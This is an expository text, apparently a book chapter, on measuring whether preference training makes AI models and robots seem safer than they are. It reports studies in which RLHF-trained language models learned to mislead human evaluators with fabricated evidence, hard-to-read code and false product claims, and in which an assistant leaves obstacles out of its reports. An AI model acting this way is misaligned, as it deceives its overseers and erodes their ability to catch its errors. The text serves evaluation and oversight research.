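An evaluator can get a warning before training starts. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with users' mistakes when answers that agree with those mistakes are overrepresented among the untrained model's highest-scoring answers. The same comparison makes sense for hazards. Suppose 10 of an untrained robot policy's 1,000 runs are dangerous, and 5 of those 10 are among the 50 highest-scoring runs. Dangerous runs make up 1% of the total but 10% of the top 50, so training on these scores will probably produce more of them. This check can't reveal danger that the untrained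 policy never shows, so the trained policy still needs its own test.

### Comparing the policy before and after training

The evaluator keeps a copy of the policy from before preference training and gives both versions the same prompts or situations. Four quantities describe each version:

- **Approval:** the share of all outputs that observers accept as good.
- **True quality:** the share that are good according to a source independent of the observers, such as an executed test, a physical margin or an expert's hazard label.
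- **Observer error:** the share of outputs that observers misjudge in either direction.
- **False approval rate:** the share of bad outputs that observers accept as good.

Approval alone can hide most of the damage. In this invented example, each version produces 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 60 | 48 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 41 | 65 |
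| Approval | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| True quality | 50% | 50% |
| Observer error | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| False approval rate | 41% | 65% |

The outputs are no better, but observers now accept 24 more of the bad ones. A developer who tracked only approval would see a 6-point gain and might call it progress. If observers give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the average overestimation error serves the same purpose as the false approval rate.

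Observers should not know which version produced an output, since those who expect the trained version to be better may judge it more leniently. They should have the same amount of time to judge each version's outputs and should see each prompt only once, because judging is easier the second time.

The evaluator should compare false approval rates only on prompts where the model fails both before and after training. If training fixes the obvious mistakes, only the subtle ones remain. Observers will miss a larger share of those, so the false approval rate will rise even though no individual output has become more misleading.

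With enough money, the evaluator can also train a third version on an accurate reward. If the false approval rate rises just as much in that version, errors in the learned reward are probably not the cause.

For a robot, both policies can run through the same simulated situations, and observers can rate the recordings. A run is a false approval if its smallest physical margin is below the chosen margin threshold but its safety rating is above the chosen rating threshold.

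### The founding experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this comparison with real people on two tasks. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described earlier.) In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run a program on sample inputs and check the results.

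The experiments used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both with 7 billion parameters. The "before" versions had learned by imitating examples, and the "after" versions had also gone through reinforcement learning. The questions had two setups with different reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest unit tests.

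Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

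| Setup | Change in approval | Observer error | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, with more than half of their yes-or-no verdicts wrong. False approvals in that setup rose by 24 points while overall approval rose by only 6, which suggests that the evaluators also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

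Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people judging questions in the two setups, and for nine of the ten students judging programs, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators. The evaluators also kept trying. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The student's own tests immediately showed errors in the earlier program but none in the trained model's.

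Wen and colleagues also trained versions with rewards based on the correct answers and the full sets of unit tests. In these versions, correctness rose, and false approvals rose far less. This is good evidence that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

The experiment has clear limits. Both models are old and tiny by current standards. People would presumably catch more mistakes with an hour to check each answer than with three minutes. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule based on a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule was a fair imitation of human judgment. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people. The experiment also measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether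 training makes dangerous outputs look safe.

### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task received the passage, so each scored an answer and its argument without any way to check them. The model in training did receive the passage, but the software cut it off so early that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained.

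A model in that position can only guess between two answers, and its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after. It could therefore learn little except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then fixed the setup that used general chat preferences. They gave the reward model and the policy the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the added reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

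Wen's team replied that it left the information out deliberately because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. But the published paper doesn't mention this choice, and the people in its own test could at least consult the passage for three minutes.

The criticism limits what can be concluded from the experiment, because a reward model without the passage lacks facts it needs, and the theory predicts trouble in that case. The results show how far training can exploit missing facts, and that real people are then misled. They are weak evidence about how often this happens when a reward model has the facts it needs.

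Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the main measurement, the human evaluation, on the repaired setup. They reran only one of the three setups, and not the one where false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. The programming result has a similar but milder flaw. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

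### Evidence from later models

Researchers at Princeton and Berkeley found a similar change in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped a customer choose among three products. The assistant could see the products' features, but the customer saw at most the prices. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback for training. According to *RLHS*, satisfaction rose steadily during this training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. Buying nothing counted as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing.

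*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what the assistant claimed about the feature that the customer had asked for. When the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the data didn't specify the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's claims had come to depend less on the facts, though its internal probabilities suggest that it had not become more confused about them.

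This supports Wen and colleagues' finding on a newer, though still small, model. But no person took part in the training, and the simulated customer could not see the features when it gave feedback. As with the missing passage, the source of the reward lacked the information needed to check the claims. The shop experiment also measures false claims, not whether people believe them.

A new round of preference training doesn't always make a model more likely to agree with users' mistakes. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two Meta models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share the same initial training but differ in the later stages that shape their answers. The older model agreed with users' mistakes 39% of the time, and the newer one 3.5%. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training made the difference.

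A before-and-after comparison can also cover what a model leaves out of its reports. Suppose a coding assistant mentions obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, less often after an update. Its reports would be more reassuring, like the installation log with its error message hidden. An evaluator can measure the change by removing a file that a task needs and counting how many reports mention it before and after the update.

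To test whether preference training caused the omissions, the developer could compare copies of the same model from just before and just after that training. A difference between two released versions wouldn't show the cause, because the versions may differ in many other ways, and a model could also leave out an obstacle because it writes shorter reports.

### How many bad outputs the test needs

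The false approval rate depends only on bad outputs, so their number limits how small a change the test can detect. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is approximately:

Bad outputs per version = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p is the false approval rate before training and q is the rate after it. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

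| False approval rate | Bad outputs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 41.0% → 65.1% | about 63 |
| 41% → 51% | about 386 |
| 41% → 46% | about 1,540 |

Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions per setup on which both versions were wrong, which was more than enough to detect a rise of 24 points. Detecting the rise on programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, takes about 107 questions, so that test was just about large enough.

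A small test that finds no change provides little reassurance. With 63 bad outputs per version, a real rise from 41% to 46% would produce a significant result less than one time in ten. The formula also assumes independent verdicts. If ten people each judge many outputs, a few lenient judges can shift the result, so the evaluator needs more judges as well as more outputs.

Finding enough bad outputs can be harder than judging them. If one output in ten is bad, an evaluator needs about 630 outputs to find 63 bad ones, and about 15,400 to find 1,540. If one robot run in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 63 dangerous runs takes about 63,000 runs. Safety tests therefore have to use situations that are likely to go wrong, chosen the same way for both versions. The false approval rate then describes those situations, not everyday use.

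### How Waymo scores a planned path

Driving research has its own version of this problem, with hazards in place of wrong answers. A planner is software that decides where a car should go over the next few seconds. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which measures how well a planned path matches paths that people have rated. It covers 20-second clips of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. The score takes four steps:

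1. At the critical moment in a clip, a model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Trained raters choose three from a varied shortlist, including at least one good path.
2. Each of the three starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can take off more if a path has several faults.
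3. Software compares the planner's path with the rated paths at three and five seconds. A path that stays close enough to a rated one receives its full score, and the score drops steeply beyond that distance.
4. The software takes the best match at each time, averages the two results and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

The deductions put safety and smooth driving on the same scale. A path with one safety fault gets 8 points, the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A planner trained on this score could offset the deduction for a hazard by driving more efficiently.

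The distance rule adds a different weakness because it does not account for which side of a rated path the planner's car is on. At 11 meters per second or more, the car can be 1.8 meters to either side after five seconds and still receive the full score. At 2 meters, a score of 10 drops to 7.7. A path 1.5 meters closer to a cyclist than the rated path therefore scores the same as one 1.5 meters farther away.

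### Asking whether a path adds a threat

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked the score against a more direct question, whether a planner's path adds a threat that was absent from the path the car actually took. Their method, FluidTest, shows annotators the two paths side by side and has them decide, with "not sure" as an option. The paper calls the car's actual path the expert path, but Waymo's clips mix human and automated driving, so the expert is not always a person.

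Sun and colleagues selected 151 of the 479 scenes in Waymo's validation set, the part for which Waymo has published ratings. They left out scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, where the expert kept going at a constant speed, or where camera errors would have put the path in the wrong place. The results therefore describe selected difficult moments, not normal traffic.

Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project. Their labels overlapped 79% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good for such a difficult judgment, but the two outsiders were less consistent. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the outsiders' lack of training. AI agents then sorted the threats into 32 categories, and people reviewed the cases the agents could not settle.

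Sun and colleagues tested their own planner, VMA, and the planners described in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) and *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

| Planner | Any added threat | Collision threat | Fault in driving quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 65% | 17% | 33% |
| RAP | 51% | 9% | 29% |
| VMA | 53% | 16% | 28% |

Sun and colleagues told annotators to flag every plausible added threat, including possible future ones, so the 65% and 51% include threats that are unlikely to cause a crash. The categories also include faults of driving quality, such as slow driving and pointless lane changes, which make up about half of Poutine's total. The collision figures are a better guide to actual risk, and 17% is still high for planners that score well.

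Sun and colleagues divided the scenes into ten groups by Rater Feedback Score, and 40% of the scenes in the highest-scoring group still had added threats. This is below every planner's overall rate, so the score may carry some information about hazards, but a high score clearly doesn't guarantee that a path is safe. The 40% is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 15 scenes, and six scenes with added threats out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%.

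Three paths with a perfect score of 10 show how the score can fail. In one, the expert yields to a cyclist and the planner doesn't. In another, the expert waits at an intersection while the planner creeps into it. In both cases, the path that raters gave 10 points made the same choice as the planner, so the expert disagreed with the raters too. In the third, the planner heads for the edge of the road on a sharp turn, but stays close enough to a good path to receive its score. Better ratings could fix the first two cases, but the third needs a better distance rule.

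Waymo's raters may have given those perfect scores because they could watch what other road users did next, while FluidTest's annotators saw only the second of video before the decision. A rater who knows that the cyclist never came close may see nothing wrong with failing to yield. But risk depends on what could have happened, and a planner has to decide without knowing the outcome, so FluidTest's question is closer to actual risk, even if its annotators were too cautious in some scenes.

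One of Sun and colleagues' arguments against the Rater Feedback Score is weaker. They expect a good measure to identify the same difficult scenes for different planners. Of the scenes where FluidTest found a threat for RAP, 73% also had one for Poutine. The overlap was only 25% between the 10% of scenes where each planner scored lowest. But FluidTest flagged around half of the scenes, and larger groups overlap more by chance. When Sun and colleagues compared each planner's lowest-scoring half instead, the overlap rose to 70%.

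### Whether training on the score caused the threats

FluidTest shows that the score tracks hazards poorly, but not that training on the score created those hazards, because neither Poutine nor RAP, as tested, is known to have learned from it. Feng, Gao and colleagues trained RAP to imitate recorded driving, with extra simulated examples of recovering from mistakes. They describe no reward based on people's ratings.

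Poutine is the more interesting case because its final version did learn from the score. Rowe and colleagues first trained a base version to imitate recorded driving, then used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward for reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated scenes. This raised its score on Waymo's test set from 7.91 to 7.99. But they had not released code or a trained model, so Sun and colleagues built their own copy. It scored 7.89, close to the base version's 7.91, so the threats in the copy's paths may have come entirely from imitation.

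The base version's score is also too close to the expert's to reveal much about hazards. On Waymo's validation scenes, the base version scored 8.12 and the expert's own paths scored 8.13. Yet FluidTest found that a copy with similar scores added a threat to the expert's path in 65% of the selected scenes.

Xu and colleagues conclude from Poutine's gain that reinforcement learning works best when its reward matches the evaluation measure. The gain shows that a planner can learn to score higher on the Rater Feedback Score, but it doesn't show how the frequency of hazards changed, if at all.

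A direct test would apply FluidTest to the base and final versions of Poutine, with annotators who don't know which is which. It would need new scenes, because the final version was trained on the validation set from which Sun and colleagues took their 151, and it would need more of them. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the threat rate from 65% to 75% takes about 326 scenes per version. Comparing the two versions scene by scene on the same set could reduce that number. Since half of the threats may be faults of driving quality, the annotators should count collision threats separately.

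## Checking how reassurance changes people's vigilance

Testing a robot by itself shows how often it fails, but whether a failure hurts anyone also depends on the people nearby, who may notice in time to step aside or press a stop button. Risk can therefore rise even when the robot gets better, if the people around it become less watchful.

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital fails once in 1,000 trips, and staff miss 20% of its failures. For simplicity, assume every missed failure causes one harm and every caught failure causes none. The developer then releases a version that fails less often. It also moves more smoothly, so staff watch it less closely.

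| | Old version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 trips | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failures that staff miss | 20% | 50% |
| Harms per 1,000 trips | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The risk doubled even though the robot failed 20% less often. A test of the robot alone would show only the improvement, and staff would probably report feeling safer.

A small loss of vigilance can cancel this improvement. At 0.8 failures per 1,000 trips, the new version is as risky as the old one once staff miss 25% of failures instead of 20%. If they miss half, the robot must fail no more than 0.4 times per 1,000 trips to match the old version.

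Less checking isn't always a mistake, though. If the new robot failed only 0.1 times per 1,000 trips, staff could miss half of its failures and the risk would still be a quarter of what it was. They would also have more time for patients. To tell whether people are relaxing too much, an evaluator needs both the robot's failure rate and the share of failures staff miss.

### When people stop checking

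Automation complacency means that the people who are supposed to monitor an automated system check it less. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that it appears when other tasks compete with monitoring for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it, so a hospital can't assume that its most experienced staff will catch what newcomers miss.

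In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at detecting failures. They compared automation of constant reliability with automation of varying reliability. After about 20 minutes, people who were also doing other tasks detected substantially fewer failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

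This is awkward for developers, because they normally aim for consistent performance. It also affects how they should test vigilance. A participant who only has to watch a robot for five minutes will probably catch more of its failures than a nurse who has worked beside it all morning. A realistic test gives people other work and lets the robot run for at least 20 minutes before its first failure.

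Complacency differs from automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or failing to act because the system gave no warning. A complacent nurse doesn't look at the robot, whereas a nurse with automation bias may look straight at it, see a mistaken green light and step into its path. Parasuraman and Manzey found that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They also report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals.

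The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because reminding people to look may help if they have stopped looking but does little if they look at the light and believe it.

### Planning a failure

The most direct test of vigilance is a failure trial. The evaluator lets the system behave correctly many times, then introduces a fault without warning and records what people do. With a physical robot, the fault must be harmless, so the evaluator can use a simulator or have the robot start a dangerous movement that a hidden safeguard will stop.

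Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, ran such a test on displays that show pedestrians what a self-driving car is about to do. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars in a room-sized simulator where they could walk freely. The car had a band of white light that pulsed to signal that it would yield. With the light off, the car yielded in some trials and drove past at 30 miles per hour in others, so participants had a reason to watch the car as well as the light.

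Before the first planned fault, the light had come on in 18 of the 36 trials, and the car had yielded every time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept going. At its current speed, it would reach the pedestrian in less than three seconds.

In that trial, 35% of participants walked onto the road. Most people had stopped at the curb first, and those who stepped out did so right after the light came on. Some realized their mistake and stepped back, while others were far enough out for the car to hit them. In the ordinary trials where the car drove past with its light off, participants almost never entered the road. The car moved the same way in both cases, so the light very likely drew people out.

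The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, which left 53. With a sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The researchers had also made the light easier to notice and understand by brightening it after people in a pilot test overlooked it and by telling participants what it meant. An untrained pedestrian might not notice it. On the other hand, participants had only one car to watch and no other task, and people on a real street are often more distracted.

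Before the failure, participants' ratings gave no sign of a problem. When the car's light was on, participants trusted the car more and felt less at risk. During the failure, average trust fell to around 2 out of 10 and perceived risk rose above 7.5, but both recovered almost at once in the trials that followed.

The second planned fault came in trial 50. The light normally came on one second before braking for one group of participants and one second after braking for the other. Nobody in the early-light group stepped out the second time, but some people in the late-light group did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing down, while the late-light group had too little time to learn this.

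One failure can change how a person behaves afterward, so only each person's first failure gives a clean measurement. The sample size is therefore the number of people, not the number of trials. By the formula used earlier for false approval rates, detecting a rise in missed failures from 20% to 50% requires about 36 people per version. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, enough to cancel the hospital robot's improvement, requires about 1,090 per version.

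A failure trial also doesn't show how often real failures happen. If a display wrongly signaled that a car would yield once in 100,000 approaches, and 35% of pedestrians believed it, 3.5 people per million approaches would step in front of a moving car. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often people step out in front of the same car when it has no display.

### When people prefer the more misleading signal

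Studies of these displays often count earlier crossing as a success. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) asked 153 people how they would cross in front of a driverless car, first without a display and then with one. The number who would cross immediately rose from one (0.65%) to 13 (8.50%). The share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%. About 80% said the display made them feel safer.

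Crossing earlier saves time if the car yields, but the survey couldn't measure what happens if it doesn't. Everyone also first answered the question without a display, so some of the change could come from seeing the scenario a second time.

An experiment on a wider road suggests that people can prefer the riskier display. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual four-lane street while a headset tracked their eyes. Some cars displayed instructions, such as "Walk", and others displayed descriptions of what they were doing, such as "Braking". When only the car in the nearest lane had a display, the average wait before crossing fell from 11.7 seconds to 7.6 with instructions and 8.9 with descriptions. When cars in both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with no displays.

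The danger arose when one car signaled that it was yielding while a car in the other lane kept going. The researchers counted pedestrians as misled if they looked at the moving car and waited for it less than people normally did when the yielding car had no display. Instructions misled people more often than descriptions did, yet participants rated instructions as more useful and more satisfying. A reward model trained on those ratings would favor instructions such as "Walk".

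This test measured attention, not collisions. Of the 45 participants, 35 were transportation researchers or practitioners, who presumably knew more than most pedestrians about how such signals can go wrong.

### Trucks that frighten people

If reassurance makes people less careful, fear might have the opposite effect. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 people aged 20 to 29, who wore virtual-reality headsets and crossed a two-lane, one-way road. Two self-driving cars or two self-driving trucks approached in the near lane and stopped, while a self-driving car in the far lane either stopped or drove on.

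The weather was either dry or rainy. From 50 kilometers per hour, the cars needed 11.2 meters to stop in dry weather and 12.4 in rain, while the trucks needed 18.0 and 22.1. After each crossing, participants rated the danger in each lane from 1 to 10.

In the first lane, participants rated trucks 3.05 points riskier than cars. Yet in dry weather, their safety margin was wider in front of trucks. The researchers think participants took more care because the trucks frightened them. Participants reached the second lane about a second later when the near vehicles were trucks, which fits that explanation.

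Rain removed the trucks' advantage and raised the danger ratings by a point. The ratings rose no more for trucks, even though a truck in the rain left no margin. People seem to have responded to the truck's size and to the weather without allowing for how much farther a truck travels on a wet road before it stops.

The first-lane result warrants caution because the statistical evidence is thin (p = 0.034 for the wider margin and 0.048 for the effect of rain) and the safety score has a flaw. To calculate the score, the researchers subtract the time at which the vehicle would have arrived without braking from the time at which the pedestrian leaves the lane. They then divide the vehicle's speed by the product of the vehicle's braking rate and this difference.

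Lower scores are supposed to mean safer crossings, but a closer call can score lower. Someone who clears the lane 2 seconds before a car would have arrived scores about −0.8, while someone who clears it by only 0.1 seconds scores about −16. Weaker brakes also lower the score, so the person with 2 seconds to spare would score about −1.3 in front of a truck with the same timing. The wider margin for trucks may therefore come partly from the formula.

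The evidence from the second lane is clearer, because the measure there is how many seconds sooner the pedestrian would reach the crossing point than the car. Trucks in the near lane reduced this lead by 1.49 seconds. About 0.40 seconds of the reduction came from people arriving later, and the researchers attribute the remaining 1.09 seconds to the trucks blocking the view of the far lane.

People did sense some of this danger. They rated the second lane a point riskier when the near vehicles were trucks, but they didn't recover the lost time despite being more afraid. So fear may protect people from the truck in front of them, but it helps much less against a car they can't see.

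### Showing where the danger is

These experiments don't rule out all signals from vehicles to pedestrians. Ye, Che and colleagues also tested three warnings in the most dangerous situation, with trucks in the near lane, rain, and a far car that didn't stop. The warnings were a three-second alarm, a sign on the near truck reading "Caution blind spot", and the same words projected by the hidden car onto the road in front of it.

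| Warning | Perceived risk in second lane | Time spent looking at near vehicle | Time advantage in second lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | +0.46 points | No significant change | No significant change |
| Sign on the truck | +0.30 points | +0.6 seconds | No significant change |
| Projection on the road | +0.87 points | −1.0 seconds | +0.26 seconds |

All three warnings made people feel less safe, but only the projection measurably improved their safety. With the sign, people kept their attention on the truck, which had already stopped, and waited 1.2 seconds longer before crossing, but they were not significantly safer from the hidden car. With the projection, they spent less time looking at the truck and took slightly longer to cross the second lane. A signal can therefore lower risk when it shows people where the danger is.

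The gain of 0.26 seconds is modest. A car at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 3.5 meters in that time, and pedestrians had lost almost six times as much time because of the trucks. The evidence isn't strong either, because each participant experienced the projection only once and the p-value of 0.029 comes from a study that compared three warnings on several outcomes. The projector is on the hidden car, so a truck maker can't provide this protection alone.

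The result is still a problem for anyone who trains a system on perceived safety. If observers ranked the crossings by how safe each one felt, they would probably put the one with no warning first and the projection last.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code or searching websites, have supervisors instead of bystanders. The following studies concern correctness, not physical harm, but the joint calculation works the same way. A mistake causes trouble if the agent makes it and the supervisor misses it.

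*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display designed to help people review an agent that uses a web browser. The standard display listed the agent's actions alongside screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence for each. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

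| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Counts calculated from the published averages show that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They gave two more correct verdicts with the new display because they rejected two fewer right answers.

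People's confidence also became less informative. With the standard display, they were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a low confidence rating was a useful sign that an answer needed another look. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases.

The checklist may explain the rise in confidence. Its green check marks were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a check mark that was reassuring but added no evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider this a possible cause but didn't test it separately. With 12 participants, the true rise in confidence could also be much smaller or larger than the measured averages.

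In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues looked more closely at where reviewers go wrong. They had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

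Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they caught the defect.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the failures, since participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. But they tested something specific to the task in only 40, and produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two others by less direct routes. The most common problem was generic checking, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake immediately.

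Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more vigilant, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. It fits what a regular AI user told them in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

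The experiment is not a full failure trial, because the defects did not follow a long run of correct work. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of a reliable agent. But one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The share of defects that people miss in real work could therefore be higher or lower than the 61% they missed here.

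Professional developers also rely on passing tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom used agents daily. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the researchers describe their supervision as "efficient, not perfect". The developers also set limits and planned the work with the agent before it started, so measuring only the final review would miss part of their supervision. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and developers elsewhere may have different habits.

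### What to record

A vigilance test should record four things for each version of the system:

| Measure | Robot or vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks made | How often and how long people look at the machine | Tests and inspections that could reveal the planned fault |
| Faults caught | Share of planned faults that people avoid or stop | Share of planned defects that people find and fix |
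| Time to intervene | Seconds from the start of the fault until someone reacts | Minutes until the reviewer finds the defect, and whether this is before release |
| Confidence against accuracy | Safety rating just before the fault, compared with what the person then did | Confidence in defects caught, compared with defects missed |

Raw activity is a poor measure of checking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone did some extra checking. Those who caught a defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the people who caught defects from those who missed them. Before the test, the evaluator should decide which checks could reveal the fault and count only those.

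Measuring how long people take to intervene is useful only if that time is compared with the time they have. A pedestrian who takes four seconds to react is too late if the car arrives in less than three, even if a questionnaire would record that they noticed the fault.

People's ratings of how carefully they checked may help measure vigilance if the evaluator compares each person's ratings across tasks. Participants rated their thoroughness higher on tasks where they caught the defect than on those where they missed it (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5). But participants who gave higher ratings overall weren't necessarily more thorough than those who gave lower ones.

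To find out whether a cue lowers vigilance, the evaluator gives one group the system with the cue and another group the same system without it, then stages the same fault for both. For example, the hospital robot could follow the same route at the same speed for both groups, but show a green light to only one. The difference between the groups' shares of missed faults is the effect of the light. Multiplying each share by the robot's failure rate in ordinary operation gives the risk of a missed failure with and without the light.

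## Collecting feedback that keeps safety and reassurance apart

Once developers know from the tests where a system goes wrong, they can change the feedback that trains it. The remedies differ in how much they rely on the observer's impression of safety. Asking better questions relies on it most and takes the least effort, so it makes sense to start there.

### Asking about safety separately

The expert who helped train the humanoid robot had to judge task success, smoothness and safe contact with a single choice. A developer can instead ask separately which attempt did the task better and whether each attempt was safe.

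In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, an influential version for language models. People compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model, and the harm judgments train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

Robots and cars make this harder because they act in long sequences, and small errors in the two models add up from step to step. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore skip both models and train the policy directly on people's answers. Their method, PreSa, works in three steps:

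1. People say which of two clips did the task better, and label each clip safe or unsafe.
2. The policy becomes more likely to act as in the preferred clips. It must also favor the actions in safe clips over those in unsafe ones, closely enough to match people's labels to a required degree.
3. An adjustable weight enforces that requirement. It grows while the policy falls short and shrinks once the policy complies.

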